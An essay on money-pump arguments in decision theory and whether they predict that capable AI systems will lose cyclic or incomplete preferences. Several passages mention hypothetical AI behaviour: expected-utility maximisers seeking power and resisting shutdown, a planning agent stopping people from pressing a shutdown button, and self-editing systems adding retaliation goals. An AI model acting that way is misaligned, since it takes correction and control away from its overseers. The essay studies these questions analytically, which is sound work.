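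In the Upfront Money Pump, backward induction requires the agent with cyclic preferences to pay, but Unexploitability forbids it, so the agent cannot meet both requirements. Gustafsson has already assumed that rationality does not depend on luck, which he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, the conflict in this one case makes the agent's preferences irrational in every situation.

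Levi died in 2018 and never replied to this argument, but his earlier work suggests where he would have objected. He would have had difficulty rejecting Preferential Invulnerability outright, because he too criticized cyclic preferences for what happens in some decision problems.

Levi would have had to reject Unexploitability. He holds that an agent has an option only if it is sure that choosing the option will bring it about. An agent that decided at the first offer to refuse everything would still expect to accept B at the second. Levi could therefore grant that the plan to refuse everything is "available" in Gustafsson's sense and deny that the agent does anything wrong by not following it.

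Gustafsson's definition also faces the objection that nobody can intend to follow a plan they know they will not follow. Gustafsson answers that forming such an intention may be irrational but still seems possible. On this view, the agent's only way to keep A may begin with an irrational intention. Gustafsson can reply that the agent's preferences are to blame, but this will persuade only those who already find Unexploitability plausible. The principle is plausible, since it looks foolish to knowingly pay for something one could keep by repeatedly doing nothing. But it is a further assumption, and Levi's point about options gives him a reason to reject it.

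### Two selves and two standards

Brian Hedden defends the exploited agent by comparing it with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, the outcome is A, and if both defect, it is A less $1, which both like less. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with A less $1. We do not conclude that either is irrational, and Hedden thinks we should treat an agent's successive selves the same way. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. The agent in the money pump has the same preferences throughout and knows what it has already done, so one would expect it to be able to coordinate with itself.

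This is a good answer for money pumps, but it does not work for Reflection. The agent who fears brainwashing will later disagree with its present self about what the bet on A is worth, and the bookmaker profits from that disagreement. Steele's reply does not work for Reflection either. The scepticism the agent expects to have tomorrow stops it from securing a refusal then, but that scepticism is no evidence of a fault in what it believes today.

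Johanna Thoma objected in 2020 that money-pump arguments rely on two different standards of success. Under the first, an agent should at each moment bring about whatever it then most prefers among the prospects still open to it. This standard supports backward induction. Under the second, the agent should do well by its preferences over the prospects that were open at the start, which supports criticising it for ending up with A less $1. Thoma argues that neither standard justifies both the backward induction and the criticism, and that some agents cannot satisfy both standards at once.

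Thoma objects to Hammond's assumption that agents should follow exactly those plans that they would pick in a single choice at the outset. Gustafsson points out that Unexploitability is weaker than this assumption. He also sees nothing wrong with adopting both standards. If an agent's preferences force it to violate one of them, the agent is irrational, which is what he set out to show. He adds that the standards never conflict for agents who obey expected utility theory, which ranks risky prospects by the probability-weighted average of their values.

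This last point proves less than it may seem to, because it depends on both standards being requirements of rationality, and someone who agrees with Levi would accept only the first. "Do what you most want" and "never drink wine" do not conflict for people who dislike wine, but that does not make it irrational to like wine.

### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choice seems to offer the agent the control that Levi says it lacks. A resolute agent in the Upfront Money Pump would plan to refuse all three offers, carry out the plan and keep A. McClennen saw such a plan as a reasonable compromise that could benefit all of the agent's earlier and later selves. Rabinowicz describes resolute choice as a possibly more realistic form of deciding on the whole series at once, because a resolute agent can still break its plan but does not.

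Gustafsson asks how this could work at the third offer, where the agent has A, could have C, and prefers C. He considers and rejects six accounts. In the simplest, the agent sticks to its plan even though it would rather not. He thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about. The plan may have been worth adopting at the first offer, but by the third it no longer serves the agent's ends.

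Adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers A to C. It then keeps A, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. Or adopting the plan might leave the agent unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson replies that people can normally break their plans. An agent that could make itself unable to break its plan would have an extra option at the first offer, like Odysseus, who could have himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. The original pump doesn't include this option, and one could add it at a price high enough to make it unattractive.

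On two other accounts, the agent cares about being steadfast. One treats this as a separate, second-order preference, and the other makes "having stuck to the plan" part of the outcome. Gustafsson argues that the first reduces to the second, because an agent's overall preferences should already include whatever it cares about. He then claims that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. On the last account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help at the third offer, because the agent does prefer C.

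The claim about caring is the most doubtful part of this case. Gustafsson acknowledges that it substantially restricts what people may prefer and departs from a purely formal theory of rationality. Many people take some pride in doing what they set out to do, and this is not obviously less rational than a taste for wine.

Gustafsson makes a similar claim about an agent that hates being exploited and would refuse the first offer for that reason. He says that the agent already knows at the first offer that it cannot rationally end up with A, and so it "should regard giving up A as a cost that will be sunk." Levi describes the agent's position in very much the same way, but he thinks it excuses the payment, while Gustafsson blames the agent's preferences for making A unattainable.

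## Does the dispute bear on whether capable AI will avoid exploitable preferences?

Some researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, which means maximising expected utility or at least acting as if they did. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that any agent that does not behave this way can be exploited, meaning that it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values." His example is somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles.

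Market rivals profit from finding such weaknesses, and natural selection works against them in animals, but these pressures act only on weaknesses that others are already exploiting. Omohundro thinks an AI system able to examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove every weakness it might have, as long as doing so did not take too many resources.

Yudkowsky (2017) gives a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, in which someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with their original slice. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he adds that humans might be unable to spot a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies, so that it would look consistent to us.

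The argument matters to AI safety because writers who make it typically go on to suggest that expected-utility maximisers will seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*.

### A verdict and a prediction

Thornley notes that philosophers often conclude from money-pump arguments that rationality requires agents to avoid the exploitable pattern, while writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced AI will in fact avoid it. A person can accept the claim about rationality without accepting the prediction about AI, or the reverse.

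If Levi is right, a money-pumped agent never passes over a better option that it could have taken, so its loss does not show that it is irrational. Anyone who argues that advanced AI will be rational, and will therefore lack exploitable preferences, then needs another reason for calling those preferences irrational. Levi has his own reason for rejecting cyclic preferences, but he does not extend it to agents with unresolved values.

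The prediction that capable AI will avoid exploitable preferences does not depend on whether those preferences are irrational. Levi concedes that the agent pays a tax on its preferences, and a tax on wine can make people drink less even if there is nothing wrong with wine. Suppose a company tests several AI trading systems and keeps the ones that make the most money. A system that pays a dollar to end up where it began will do worse than one that does not, and the company will drop it regardless of whether the system could have chosen to keep A at the first offer.

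Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) also treats the two issues separately. It defends AI systems that follow absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing, rather than maximise expected value. Barrington answers the charge of irrationality by arguing that an agent that cares about its duties is no worse off by its own standards when it gives up a better outcome to fulfil them. Whether the system would learn to drop the prohibition depends instead on what its training rewards. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. If developers penalise the system for prescribing it, even when the patient recovers, the system gains nothing by unlearning the prohibition.

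### When the tax is worth avoiding

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) doubts that the pressure on AI systems will be strong enough to remove every exploitable preference. An exploiter has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it, and have the means to do so. For example, if the preference concerns a rare mineral, the exploiter needs some of the mineral to trade.

Pumps that work against agents with foresight require even more. The exploiter must come back after a refusal or, in the Upfront Money Pump, be ready to hand over B or C if the agent declines to pay. The agent must also believe this will happen. A capable AI system would presumably have foresight, so a passing opportunist using the standard pump would get nothing from it. Losses can occur without an exploiter, as they do for Omohundro's driver, but Bales points out that this gives a system reason to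 fix only the preferences that are likely to cause losses in ordinary circumstances.

Fixing preferences also takes effort that could go into understanding the stock market, where people who know less lose money without having cyclic preferences. And a system that designs its own successor may not want the successor to be free of cycles. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would be willing to pay to get A rather than C. The original system prefers C to A, so if it cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about, it will think the successor is paying to make things worse. Removing cycles is also in tension with Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their goals from change, since a system with cyclic preferences would have to change its goals to escape the pump.

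Bales adds that some organisations have kept this weakness despite heavy competition. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when no member has cyclic preferences. On a board of three, one pair may prefer X to Y, another pair Y to Z, and the remaining pair Z to X. Presumably boards keep voting because hardly anyone exploits the cycles, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. The comparison is only suggestive, since developers can retrain an AI system more easily than shareholders can redesign a board.

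Bales makes a weaker prediction, that development will push AI systems towards unexploitable preferences, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Even a system that nobody could money-pump might not maximise expected utility. The theory's continuity axiom rules out an agent that would pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some disaster. Such an agent may be making a poor bargain, but it does not suffer a certain loss, and Bales finds no money pump that exploits it.

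*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) proposes leaving Dutch books out of the debate and arguing directly about which kinds of agent are easier to train, are more competitive, and would remain stable once AI systems do AI research. It also denies that maximising utility is dangerous in itself, because an agent's utility function can cover its own actions or a narrow task. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack its opponent.

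### If a system can bind itself

Levi's verdict on the money pump assumes that the agent cannot make its later choices in advance, but some AI systems might be able to. A system that could edit its own code might set itself to refuse the next three offers, and so keep A through a single present choice. Omohundro describes a related case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which a system might add a desire for retaliation to its own goals and show others that it had done so, to deter attacks.

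By Levi's test, software that can edit itself would be irrational to pay the dollar, though he was not writing about such systems. But this ability also weakens the prediction, because a system that can easily bind itself to refuse has no need to give up its cyclic preferences. Competition would not select against those preferences either, since they would cause no loss.

The system would still have to decide what to bind itself to. In the Upfront Money Pump it could secure A, B or C, but whichever it chose, it would prefer one of the others. Gustafsson discusses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything the agent likes less than that option. The rule excludes A less $1, because the agent prefers A both to A less $1 and to B, the only option it likes less than A less $1. A system that followed the rule would therefore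 keep its dollar, but the rule doesn't exclude A, B or C or settle which of them to choose. Levi would say that the system's preferences leave no acceptable choice among the three.

### Preferences with gaps

The debate about AI has focused on incomplete preferences. Thornley has proposed using them to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The design would fail if capable systems inevitably came to rank all their options.

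Someone can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, a person cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot when a dollar is added to the egg. If the person were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. The job candidate who has not decided how to weigh rank against salary may likewise lack a preference between the full professorship, A, and the associate professorship, B, without being indifferent.

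The Single-Souring Money Pump, which Ruth Chang suggested and Gustafsson discusses, targets such a gap. The candidate holds A and can trade it for B. If they do, the exploiter offers A less $1 in exchange for B. The candidate prefers neither A to B nor B to A less $1, so they may make both trades and lose a dollar for nothing. But they are equally free to refuse, and if they stop at B, the exploiter has only swapped one post for another. The gap therefore allows the candidate to pay but doesn't compel them to, as cyclic preferences do in the pumps with foresight.

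In an example that Gustafsson reports, Rabinowicz imagines an agent that, like Levi's candidate, is undecided between rankings, here two. One ranks B first, then A, then A less $1. The other ranks A first, then A less $1, then B. Trading A for B makes sense on the first ranking, and then trading B for A less $1 makes sense on the second. But both rank A above A less $1, so neither supports making both trades. Rabinowicz concludes that a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. No choice is dominated under Levi's test here either, because the agent cannot yet choose A less $1 at the first offer and can no longer choose A at the second.

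Gustafsson thinks the first trade is irrational whatever happens next, because it cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A and might lead to something worse. A cautious agent would therefore keep A. He builds a longer pump, the Precaution Money Pump, to exploit cautious agents. The agent starts with A, and the offers end once it accepts one. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | What a cautious agent does |
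|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B less $1 | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B less $1 | Accepts B |
| Second | A less $2 | B | Either |
| First | A less $1 | A less $2 or B | Accepts A less $1 |

If the agent refuses the first offer, it might lose $2, and it cannot end up with anything it prefers to A minus $1. It therefore pays $1, although refusing all four offers would have left it with A.

### A policy that remembers refusals

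Thornley argues that an agent with gaps can avoid every pump of this kind by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the Single-Souring pump, an agent that has given up A will not accept A less $1, so if it trades at all, it stops at B.

The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that had refused A less $1 would not take A less $2 at the second offer, and one that had refused B would not take B less $1 at the fourth. An agent that refused the first offer would therefore end up with A or B. Neither is worse than A less $1, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay as a precaution.

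Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent foresees the offers and that its strict preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Suppose it has passed up A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would not have passed up A.

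A resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to choose against them, while the agent with gaps only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson would still call the policy irrational, because A is no longer available at the second offer and its loss is a sunk cost. Even if he is right, a system trained to follow the policy would keep its money, which is what matters for the prediction.

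Thornley also claims more broadly that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk making dominated choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but their theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences. A critic answered with a short proof that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles does not establish expected utility theory. The critic had already acknowledged that giving every swap a price assumes completeness.

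In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given what it can still do, and follows any that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. The agent's preferences do not have to be transitive, as long as no cycle in them contains a strict preference.

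### Would a capable system fill the gaps?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a system with gaps in its preferences has reason to close them even if nobody tries to exploit it. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and must both agree to any change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Their vetoes block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, although both would rather end up with pepperoni than stay with mushroom.

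They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto with some probability, and David gives up his with some other probability. If they choose the probabilities correctly, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain, and repeating this kind of contract wherever it works eventually gives the pair a complete ranking.

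This argument supports the prediction better than the Single-Souring pump does. It needs no exploiter, and Levi's point about unavailable options does not apply because John and David can sign the contract now. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the argument may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely.

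Petersen rejects the conclusion that gaps lead to dominated strategies, since an agent can avoid such strategies by following Dynamic Strong Maximality. The disagreement is then about whether an agent that does so still has gaps in any useful sense. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

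A commenter on Petersen's article objects that this only changes when the agent completes its preferences. It does so when it picks its plan, and from then on acts as though they were complete. If the plan involved keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent would stop people from pressing it, even if it had chosen the plan arbitrarily.

Petersen also considers systems that face choices they had not foreseen. If the choices involve only outcomes the system already knew about, the gaps in its preferences remain. New outcomes can close some of these gaps in practice, but if the outcomes fall into groups that the system cannot compare with one another, it can still choose the best of any group. These results show that the system would not end up ranking everything, but they do not answer the commenter's worry about what it does once it has a plan. Another critic of *There are no coherence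 theorems* asked for a concrete case of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The request is reasonable because a proof that such a system could avoid losses does not show that developers would find it easy to build or worth using.

### Telling the patterns apart

An AI system's choices between pairs of options are not enough to show that its preferences are cyclic, since unresolved values like those of Levi's candidate can produce the same circle of choices. A system forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it has no preference between them.

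Thornley's extra dollar suggests a better test. Suppose a system sometimes picks A and sometimes B. If a small improvement to either one makes the system choose it every time, the system was indifferent. If its choices stay mixed, it probably has a gap in its preferences. A system that remembers its refusals could have many gaps and never lose money, so to find out whether anyone could exploit the gap, a tester would also have to make a series of offers and tell the system about them in advance.
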